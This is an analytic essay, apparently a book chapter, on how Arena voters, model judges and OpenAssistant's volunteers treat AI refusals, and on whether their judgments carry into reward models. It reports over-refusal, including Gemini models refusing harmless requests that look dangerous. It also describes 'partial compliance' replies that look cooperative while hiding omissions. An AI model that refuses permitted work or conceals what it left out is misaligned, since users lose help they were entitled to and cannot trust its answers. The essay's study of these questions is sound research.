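Arena, a website that opened in April 2023, collects unpaid judgments on a larger scale than OpenAssistant did. Visitors type whatever they like and vote between two anonymous models' replies, and the site has released many of these votes as preference data. Arena gives voters no rules about harm, so the votes show how people treat refusals when they have only their own opinions to go on.

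### Who votes on Arena

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes by January 2024, fewer than three each on average. English accounted for 77% of the conversations and Chinese for 5%, and no other language reached 2%. According to *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026), the released records consist of the prompt, the two replies, the models' names and the vote, so they reveal even less about the voters than OpenAssistant's survey did about its volunteers.

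Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that people visit Arena to evaluate models, and that their conversations contain more edge cases and ill-defined tasks than those on a site where people do everyday work. Someone who asks Arena how to pick a lock may only want to see which model complies. Voting is also voluntary, so the data leave out everyone who read both replies and didn't vote.

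Each prompt gets a single vote, so nobody can measure disagreement about a particular refusal. But voters' tastes clearly differ. From about 128,000 Arena comparisons, Fradkin and colleagues estimated that a system that picks among ten models' replies would beat the best single model 54% of the time if it used only the prompt, and 65% if it also used the voter's tastes.

Chiang and colleagues asked voters only which of two replies was better, because they thought it would be difficult to get so many people to apply the same grading rules. They identified unsafe conversations using OpenAI's moderation classifier, which flagged 3% of requests, rather than the votes. A voter who considers a reply dangerous can only prefer the other one, declare a tie or press a button marked "both are bad".

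The site's designers also proposed a test for suspicious voters that compares a person's votes with other people's votes on the same models. It might catch someone trying to rig the rankings, but it could also flag a sincere voter who always prefers the more cautious model.

### How often refusals win

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 Arena comparisons from single-request conversations. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier on them to label the rest. The classifier agreed with the hand labels on 88% of the replies held back for testing. The labels covered ethical refusals, technical refusals, where the model lacks the ability or information to answer, and disclaimers, where the reply raises an ethical or technical concern but still attempts an answer.

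| Type of reply | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |

Ethical refusals did worst by a wide margin, and this wasn't just because refusals are often short and short replies tend to lose on Arena. After Pasch adjusted for length, similarity to the prompt and the models involved, an ethical refusal was still 37 percentage points less likely to win than a normal reply, compared with 21 points for a technical refusal.

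The figures for disclaimers matter more for OpenAssistant, which preferred warnings to refusals in its guidelines. An answer with an ethical disclaimer beat a normal reply nearly seven times as often as an ethical refusal did. If OpenAssistant's volunteers had similar tastes, the guidelines roughly matched what they already preferred.

Ties are harder to interpret because they presumably include votes for "both are bad", which Pasch doesn't report separately. A voter who was appalled by an answer and annoyed by the refusal next to it would then be counted the same way as one who liked them equally.

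### Whether voters accept refusals of harmful requests

Pasch concludes that voters mind refusals less when the request really was harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30% of the prompts that had led to ethical refusals. Refusals won 11% of the time on these prompts and 7% of the time on the unflagged ones, which included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

However, this comparison doesn't take into account what the other model did. If a request is plainly harmful, both models are more likely to refuse, and a refusal has a much better chance against another refusal than against an answer. Suppose voters' attitudes are exactly the same for flagged and unflagged prompts. Against an answer, a refusal wins 4% of the time, loses 62% and ties 34%. Against another refusal, it wins 20%, loses 20% and ties 60%. Only the first of these figures comes from Pasch's data,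 and the others are guesses. The only difference between the two kinds of prompt is how often the other model also refuses:

| | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated, if the other model refuses 19% of the time | 7% | 54% | 39% |
| Pasch's unflagged prompts | 7% | 55% | 38% |
| Calculated, if the other model refuses 44% of the time | 11% | 44% | 45% |
| Pasch's flagged prompts | 11% | 43% | 45% |

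The calculation matches the published figures almost perfectly, even though it assumes that voters are no more tolerant of refusals when the request is harmful. This doesn't prove Pasch wrong, but the figures are compatible with voters who ignore how dangerous a request is. Comparing only the cases in which one model refused and the other answered would settle whether voters take the danger into account.

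The figures for particular kinds of harm are even less reliable. Refusals won 17% of the time on prompts flagged for hate and 5% on those flagged as sexual, but these categories contain only 41 and 42 refusals. Pasch also gives identical win, loss and tie rates for the 42 sexual prompts and the 234 violent ones, which may be a copying error.

### When the alternative is toxic

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in *EVALTREE* while looking for models' weaknesses. They sorted Arena's prompts into a tree of increasingly specific skills and ranked 64 models separately at each branch. At a branch for ethical and inclusive communication, the small open models Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B ranked far above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Many of the prompts there were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer the models that complied.

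In comparisons between a reply flagged as toxic and one that wasn't, the flagged reply won 50.89% of the time, the unflagged reply won 28.02%, and the remaining 21% had no winner. Flagged replies therefore won nearly twice as often as unflagged ones.

These numbers don't measure the penalty for refusing, because an unflagged reply may be a polite answer that ignored half the request rather than a refusal. A toxic reply can also be a good one. If a playwright asks for a bigot's speech, a convincing answer will probably trigger a toxicity classifier.

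Zeng and colleagues call the result a flaw in Arena because voters' preferences can diverge from the values that developers aim for. That is a reasonable complaint about a leaderboard people use to decide which model is best, but it assumes that the developers are right about what a model should refuse. The result itself shows only that Arena's voters and the companies disagree, and anyone who trains a model on the votes adopts the voters' judgments.

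### Human voters and model judges

Ethical refusals win more often when developers replace human voters with a model. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs of replies that human voters had judged. Ethical refusals won 8% of the time with human voters, 31% with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama.

Part of this gap comes from ties, which the models declared much less often than people did. Leaving out the ties gives a fairer comparison:

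| Judge | Ethical refusals: share of decided votes won | Technical refusals: share of decided votes won |
|---|---|---|
| Arena voters | 14% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32% | 27% |

Model judges are about as likely as voters to favour a technical refusal, but more than twice as likely to favour an ethical one. Pasch suggests that developers trained these models to favour safe behaviour, so the models rate it more highly. If so, a developer who uses GPT-4o to rank replies partly adopts OpenAI's views about refusing.

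A reward model trained on Arena's votes would score an ethical refusal about 1.85 points below competing responses (the natural logarithm of 51/8). One trained on GPT-4o's verdicts would score it only 0.48 points below. Both would score the refusal lower, which fits Zhang, Wang and colleagues' result for model judges.

### What users do after a refusal

Voting takes little effort, so someone who votes against a refusal may not care much about it. Chat logs record what users do next. Liu and colleagues searched logs from LMSYS, the group that launched Arena, and WildChat, which offered free access to GPT models, for praise and complaints that users wrote after a model's reply. Refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in the LMSYS logs and under 1% in WildChat. They were about as common before complaints as before praise or randomly chosen messages, which at first sight suggests that refusals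 hardly matter to users.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. With samples of 1,000 replies, each LMSYS group contained about 25 refusals, so the refusal rate before complaints would have had to be more than 50% higher to stand out. The program that detected feedback was also right only 55% of the time when it sorted the messages of whole conversations into praise, complaint or neither. Most importantly, a user who closes the window after a refusal writes no complaint.

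Liu and colleagues found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read some of these prompts, they saw users congratulating a model for answering an improper request, sometimes to coax it further.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, counted the users who left. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. In one case, two people sent Vicuna-13b the same request for a violent speech by a gangster. The model refused the first, who left, and answered the second, who carried on. Kireyev estimates the effect of a refusal by comparing how often refused and answered users send another message across many such cases.

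Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of a model and a group of users. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and the drops for later versions were 13.4 and 9.8 points.

Comparing refused users with everyone else can be badly misleading, because people who send risky requests are more likely to leave early whatever the reply. For the model Koala-13b, refused users were 21 points less likely to continue, but the gap shrank to 3 points once Kireyev accounted for the prompts. The effect of a refusal depends on the users as well as the model. A refusal by GPT-4o made users 7.6 points less likely to continue in ordinary traffic, but only 2.9 points less likely in a sample chosen for risky prompts.

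Continuing a conversation after a refusal is also an ambiguous sign. Among one group of GPT-3.5 users, refusals seemed to make more people continue, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. Of the messages they wrote after a refusal, 78% tried to get round it by repeating or escalating the request.

### Wording and motives

All this evidence comes from refusals that models happened to produce. Some of those were probably irritating in themselves, and a voter may agree that a model should decline but still resent being lectured. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, studied the language of chatbots' refusals as a form of moral regulation and found that they tend to open with an apology but still raise the stakes.

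In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) deliberately varied the wording of refusals. They gave 480 Americans a neutral request and a motive for making it, such as asking for classic jokes either to compile a coffee-table book or to turn them into something offensive. The reply was either a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal: a flat no, a no with reasons, an offer of something related, or a vague answer that left out anything usable, which the researchers called partial compliance.

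Participants liked full answers best. Among the refusals, they preferred partial compliance, which lowered their positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The assigned motive hardly affected ratings overall, although refusals annoyed participants given a malicious motive somewhat more than those given an innocent one.

The result is better evidence about the manners people expect from a model than about whether they want it to help with malicious plans. Zheng and colleagues had checked that none of the replies contained anything harmful, so even the "malicious" participants who got a full answer received only ordinary jokes. These participants were also playing a part, and someone who pretends to want offensive material loses nothing if the model withholds it.

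Partially compliant replies are also designed to look cooperative without disclosing that they leave something out, a drawback that ratings can't reveal. Such a reply would have broken OpenAssistant's rule against dodging questions, however much readers liked it.

Giving reasons is a more honest way to soften a refusal. In the experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), explanations raised participants' average satisfaction with occasional refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, but participants were still less satisfied with refusals than with made-up answers. If voters react the same way, some votes against refusals may reward confident falsehoods. On Arena, Pasch found that ethical refusals won 9 percentage points more often for each standard deviation of added length, perhaps because longer ones contained explanations or alternatives. A gain of that size would still leave their win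 rate well below the 36% for normal replies.

### Telling the explanations apart

A voter may reject a refusal because they think the request was harmless, because they find the refusal rude, or because they want what the model withheld. Only the first reason implies that they disagree with the developer about harm. A voter who objects to the tone may agree with the developer about harm, and one who wants the content may not have thought about harm at all. A single vote can reflect all three reasons.

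None of the studies can separate voters' reaction to a refusal from their reaction to its wording. Pasch acknowledges that a vote doesn't reveal the voter's reason. Kireyev holds the prompt nearly constant but still can't isolate the effect of wording. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4, curt refusals lost 16.6 points and long ones 9.6, which suggests that both the refusal and its wording matter. Zheng and colleagues varied the wording, but their participants didn't actually want the content.

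An experiment that could do it would start with real requests and have a separate panel rate how dangerous each one is. The researchers would pair an answer either with a curt refusal or with a courteous one that gives a reason, and assign the pairs at random. Then both the person who made the request and some strangers would vote on the same pair. Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Why voters reject the refusal | What the experiment should find |
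|---|---|
| They think the request is harmless | Refusals win more often as the panel's danger rating rises |
| They find the refusal rude | The courteous refusal wins more often than the curt one |
| They want the content | Strangers choose the refusal more often than the person who asked |

If refusals normally win 4% of the time, about 550 votes on each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 8%. The harder problem is ethical, since the researchers would have to show people real answers to dangerous requests. They could avoid producing new ones by taking pairs that Arena has already collected, removing the worst, and asking strangers to vote on the rest. This wouldn't test the wording, but it would show whether the original voters were unusually keen on the answers.

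It would also help with the problem that Arena's voters choose their own prompts. People who enjoy testing a model's limits probably see far more refusals than people who want help with a spreadsheet, so they cast more of the votes on refusals. Pasch's 8% therefore describes the people who encountered refusals, who may not be typical even of Arena's voters. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, address this selection with a statistical model of both the decision to send a risky prompt and the choice between replies.

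### Voting for oneself and ranking for others

If the man with motor neurone disease had asked Arena where assisted suicide is legal and received Anna's list of countries and Ben's refusal, only he would have voted between them. If he had chosen the list, we would have learned that he wanted it, but not whether he thought an assistant should give it to everyone in his position.

On OpenAssistant, volunteers would have used the guidelines to rank the two replies to someone else's question. Their rankings would show how they interpreted the rule on self-harm, while the man's vote shows which reply he preferred.

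The difference between Arena voters and rankers with guidelines matters most when an answer could endanger other people. On Arena, a person who asks how to make poison gas is the only judge of whether the model should have answered. He is an especially poor judge of that, and the people he could harm have no vote. A ranker with guidelines can at least consider them, although she may do it badly or not at all.

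Instructions can also change what a preference dataset rewards. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's data and gave them extra information about each reply, including whether it was a refusal. They report that these features had weak effects on their own and mattered mainly in combination. One possible reason is that refusals would tend to lose in Anthropic's helpfulness data and win in its harmlessness data, so the effects could largely cancel out. Arena voters are asked only which reply they prefer, and refusals lose heavily there.

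The penalty on Arena is therefore a poor estimate of how OpenAssistant's volunteers treated refusals. A researcher could check this directly by using the ranks released in OASST1 to find prompts that received both a refusal and an answer, then counting how often the refusal ranked above the answer. If the figure were about 4%, the guidelines probably made little difference. A much higher figure would be harder to explain, because OpenAssistant's rankers were usually judging replies to other people's questions, and people wrote most of the refusals they saw. Isolating the effect of the guidelines would require giving the same pairs of replies to two random groups of volunteers and showing the guidelines to only one group.

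## Whether the judgments show up in trained models

The volunteers' judgments about harm affect users only if training passes them on to a model. Kilcher and colleagues report "a high degree of consistency" between their guidelines and the outputs of models trained on OASST1, but they give no figures and don't describe how they checked. The guidelines also cover politeness, tone and formatting, so a model could follow most of them and still rarely warn the man with the painkillers.

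Even a careful check would have needed a comparison with models trained on other data. A model trained on ChatGPT's replies would probably also be polite and often give warnings, so it might have seemed to follow OpenAssistant's guidelines without any of the volunteers' data. The team warned that its own models might behave unsafely and recommended them only for academic research.

### The political test

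Kilcher and colleagues also gave a model trained on OpenAssistant's conversations some of the political questionnaires that the researcher David Rozado had earlier given to ChatGPT. They standardised the prompts, drew several answers to each question and kept the most common one. They found their model "more balanced and varied" in its leanings than ChatGPT, but call this result very preliminary because researchers hadn't yet agreed on how to run such tests.

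That caution is justified because counting only the most common answer gives a model that agrees with a statement 55% of the time the same result as one that always agrees. ChatGPT's results also came from Rozado's study, so the two models may not have been tested in quite the same way. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) later compared eleven models using 30 variations of the prompts. The wording significantly changed the results, and the Political Compass Test, a popular questionnaire of this kind, exaggerated some models' bias.

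Even a reliable finding of balance would have two possible explanations. The volunteers may have had varied political views, or they may have followed the guidelines' rule about presenting more than one viewpoint, which could produce balance even if they all had the same politics.

### Guanaco's bias scores

Guanaco is a better test because its base model is known and all its tuning data came from OpenAssistant's OASST1 dataset. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues introduced it in their 2023 paper *QLoRA*. They tuned Meta's LLaMA on 9,209 conversations from the dataset, keeping only the top-ranked reply at each step, so both the writers and the rankers influenced the result.

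CrowS-Pairs tests models on pairs of sentences in which one is more stereotyped than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs for which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, so 50 means no overall preference. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 66.6 overall and Guanaco scored 43.5. On religion, LLaMA scored 79.0 and Guanaco scored 38.7.

Dettmers and colleagues concluded that tuning on OASST1 seemed to reduce the base model's bias, though they were unsure whether this would hold for other kinds of bias. Their comparison shows that tuning changed something, but they didn't report the same test for LLaMA tuned on other instruction data, so any set of polite conversations might have had this effect. The test is also questionable, since Blodgett and colleagues found in 2021 that many of its sentence pairs were badly constructed. And it measures which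 sentence a model assigns a higher probability, not whether the model warns or refuses.

### A left-leaning reward model with OpenAssistant's name

Reward models should reveal the rankers' judgments more directly. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three public reward models, including one from OpenAssistant, in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic, and compared the scores each reward model gave them.

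All three models gave higher scores to the left-leaning statements on average, but the difference depended heavily on the topic. In a regression covering all three, right-leaning statements scored 1.37 points lower than left-leaning ones on climate change but 0.13 points higher on taxation.

The OpenAssistant model that Fulay and colleagues tested almost certainly never learned from the volunteers' rankings, so this result shouldn't be taken as evidence of the volunteers' politics. Fulay and colleagues do name OpenAssistant's data among the standard preference datasets behind such models. But the page for OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023) lists four training datasets, none of them OASST1: OpenAI's summary comparisons, its WebGPT comparisons, a set of synthetic replies, and Anthropic's preference data. The team uploaded the model on 1 February 2023, ten weeks before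 it released OASST1. If the model's politics came from any group of raters, they were mostly people working for OpenAI and Anthropic.

A reward model's political lean may not come from raters. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets and three sizes of model, after removing the little political content they could find. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still favoured left-leaning statements. Differences in style might explain this for one of the datasets, but the team couldn't explain most of the lean.

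*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) offers another explanation, which is that the usual goals of being helpful, honest and harmless correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. If so, conservative volunteers who faithfully applied a harmlessness rule might also produce a left-leaning model.

### Reward models that did learn from the volunteers

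*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined seven reward models, including three from OpenAssistant. At least one of these was trained on the volunteers' rankings. OpenAssistant says it trained its larger Pythia reward model on its own conversations in English, Spanish, German and French, a tenth of Anthropic's preference data, and SHP, a dataset that derives preferences from Reddit votes.

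Elle had each reward model score every possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys, converted the scores into percentages, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The order of the groups, from closest match to furthest, was fairly similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education.

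That doesn't sound much like the young men who answered OpenAssistant's survey. Reward models trained on other people's preferences produced a similar order, so the volunteers probably weren't the cause.

The method also has a weakness that could affect both the order and the size of the match. Suppose 60% of a group chooses answer A over answer B. If a reward model scores A five points higher than B, the method converts that gap to 99% for A, which is 39 percentage points off. If another model scores A 0.1 points lower than B, the result is 47.5%, which is only 12.5 percentage points off. The second model seems to represent the group better, even though it gives the group's less popular answer a higher score. The method therefore favors reward models with small gaps between their scores and groups whose members spread their answers evenly.

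Elle also tested for stereotypes. In one item, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. One version adds that the Christian confessed, and the other leaves the answer open. OpenAssistant's two Pythia reward models tended to favour replies saying that nobody can know. This fits the guidelines' ban on unfounded assumptions, but it is wrong when the text includes a confession. On another test, the smaller Pythia model chose absurd replies about as often as sensible ones, so it may not have understood the questions. OpenAssistant's third model, based on DeBERTa, tended to prefer the stereotyped answer.

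### Writers may matter more than rankers

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured separately how imitating example replies and learning from preference data change the opinions a model expresses. Models answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at intervals during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

In the first stage, models imitated replies from either WildChat's real conversations or Alpaca's synthetic ones. On immigration, training a small Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca left neutral answers almost unchanged and raised supportive ones by 15 points. These shifts were in line with the datasets, where 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and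 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on standard preference data and concluded that this did little to change their opinions. Their figures are less clear-cut than that. With the preference dataset UltraFeedback, the share of supportive answers changed as follows:

| Training method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +5 points | +11 points | +20 points |
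| DPO | +7 points | +2 points | +1 point |
| SimPO | +11 points | +18 points | +27 points |

Some of these changes are larger than the 15 points that Bhatia and colleagues treat as a meaningful effect of Alpaca. So preference data seems to have usually, but not always, changed opinions less than example replies did.

The team thinks the effect was small because the preferred and rejected replies mostly took the same position and differed in style. This agrees with what Obi and colleagues found in Anthropic's data. To check, the team built pairs in which one reply supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive replies were preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points. PPO, the method that OpenAssistant used, hardly changed it, probably because PPO penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Weakening the penalty allowed larger changes.

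If OpenAssistant's models learned in the same way, Anna's and Ben's replies about assisted suicide would have mattered more than the votes on them. Rankers still indirectly influenced models such as Guanaco, since ranking Ben's refusal second could remove it from the training examples.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* examines behavior that is closer to a judgment of harm than an opinion on immigration is. Researchers started with versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining, then trained them on Gemini's example replies. The resulting models refused harmless requests that looked dangerous, and answered harmful ones unsafely, about as often as the released versions did, so later training apparently added little. The researchers limit this conclusion to Gemini, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the example replies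 from that of pretraining.

Removing a kind of reply from the training examples may not remove the behaviour. Google DeepMind's follow-up paper, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, reports that filtering out examples with an undesirable trait often works surprisingly poorly. If refusals behave like the traits in that study, a developer could delete every refusal from OASST1 and still get a model that refuses.

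### What the base model contributes

A reward model starts as a language model that has already been trained on a great deal of text before it is trained on any rankings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that this earlier training still affects its scores. In one case, a developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. For a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

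The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings, and compared how each model ranked words about personal achievement and relationships. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. It was small when the models were trained on about 100,000 preference pairs or more. A gap between Qwen, a Chinese model, and each of the other two remained even after 100,000 pairs.

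OASST1 is probably too small to reach that number. Its 69,614 assistant replies would form 69,614 pairs if volunteers had written three replies to every prompt, and half as many under the published limit of two. The threshold is a rough guide because it comes from two small base models and two kinds of words, and judgments about dangerous advice may need more or fewer examples. Still, two developers who trained reward models on the volunteers' rankings could get noticeably different values if they started from different base models.

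### Shortcuts and human-written replies

A reward model can also predict people's choices without learning their reasons. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping samples of PRISM and 25 of Community Alignment. This let them compare how well it predicted a person's choice with and without that choice in the training data.

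On PRISM, the reward model relied heavily on signs of which language model had written a reply. When scoring unfamiliar pairs, it also relied too much on simple cues such as length and whether the reply complied with the request. Suppose volunteers prefer answers to refusals on 95 ordinary requests and refusals on five dangerous ones. A reward model that learns to always favor compliance will match 95% of their preferences but get all five judgments about harm wrong.

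Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the reward model could memorise the training choices of Community Alignment participants with at most a secondary education, but did much worse on unfamiliar choices by this group. Most of these participants had joined in a second round of recruitment meant to make the sample more representative. Adding an under-represented group to a dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model learns to judge as its members do.

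OpenAssistant had a further problem with shortcuts, because its reward models were trained mainly on replies written by people but had to score replies written by a model. If careful volunteers both spelled correctly and included warnings, a reward model could have done well in training by rewarding good spelling, and might never have learned to reward warnings. Language models rarely misspell anything, so spelling would not help it choose between their replies.

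Kilcher and colleagues suspected that human-written replies were one reason reinforcement learning helped their models less than it had helped InstructGPT. Their LLaMA model with reinforcement learning scored higher than the version without it in a chat comparison (1,068 rating points to 979) but lower on a programming test. These results concern general ability, so the effect on warnings and refusals is unknown.

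### Isolating the volunteers' influence

A proper test would have a group of volunteers and a group of contractors rank the same replies to the same prompts under the same guidelines. For the painkiller question, the replies might be a plain answer, an answer with a warning, and a refusal. The researchers would then train a separate copy of the same base model on each group's rankings, with the same settings, and count how often the two models warn or refuse on new requests.

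Researchers comparing models trained on volunteers' and contractors' rankings would need a second, similar group of volunteers as a baseline, as they would in a rerun of the data collection. Suppose a model trained on the contractors' rankings refuses 14% of test requests and one trained on the first volunteers' rankings refuses 10%. If a model trained on the second volunteers' rankings refuses 13%, most of the apparent difference between volunteers and contractors could be due to chance. Repeating the training from several random starting points would show how much of the variation comes from training itself.

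This design isolates the effect of the rankers. Since the evidence from Bhatia and colleagues suggests that example replies usually matter more than rankings, each group should also write its own replies to the same prompts, which would be used to train a second set of models. This would cost more, and the results would be harder to interpret because contractors might write replies that are longer or more accurate as well as more cautious.

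*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest existing experiment. They collected 27,375 ratings of model replies from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then tuned models on different social groups' preferences. Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and the models behaved differently depending on whose preferences they were tuned on. Preserving disagreement when combining the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote. These results make it plausible that OpenAssistant's mostly male pool and its three-person votes affected the models trained on its data, but they don't show by how much.

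No published experiment of this kind appears to compare OpenAssistant's volunteers with paid contractors. The rankings are anonymous, so nobody can reconstruct one from them, but the replies carry account identifiers. A researcher could train one model on the heaviest contributors' replies and another on an equal number of replies from everyone else. This would be a weaker test because the two groups mostly answered different prompts, but it would cost little and could show whether the heaviest contributors' replies make a model refuse more or less often.
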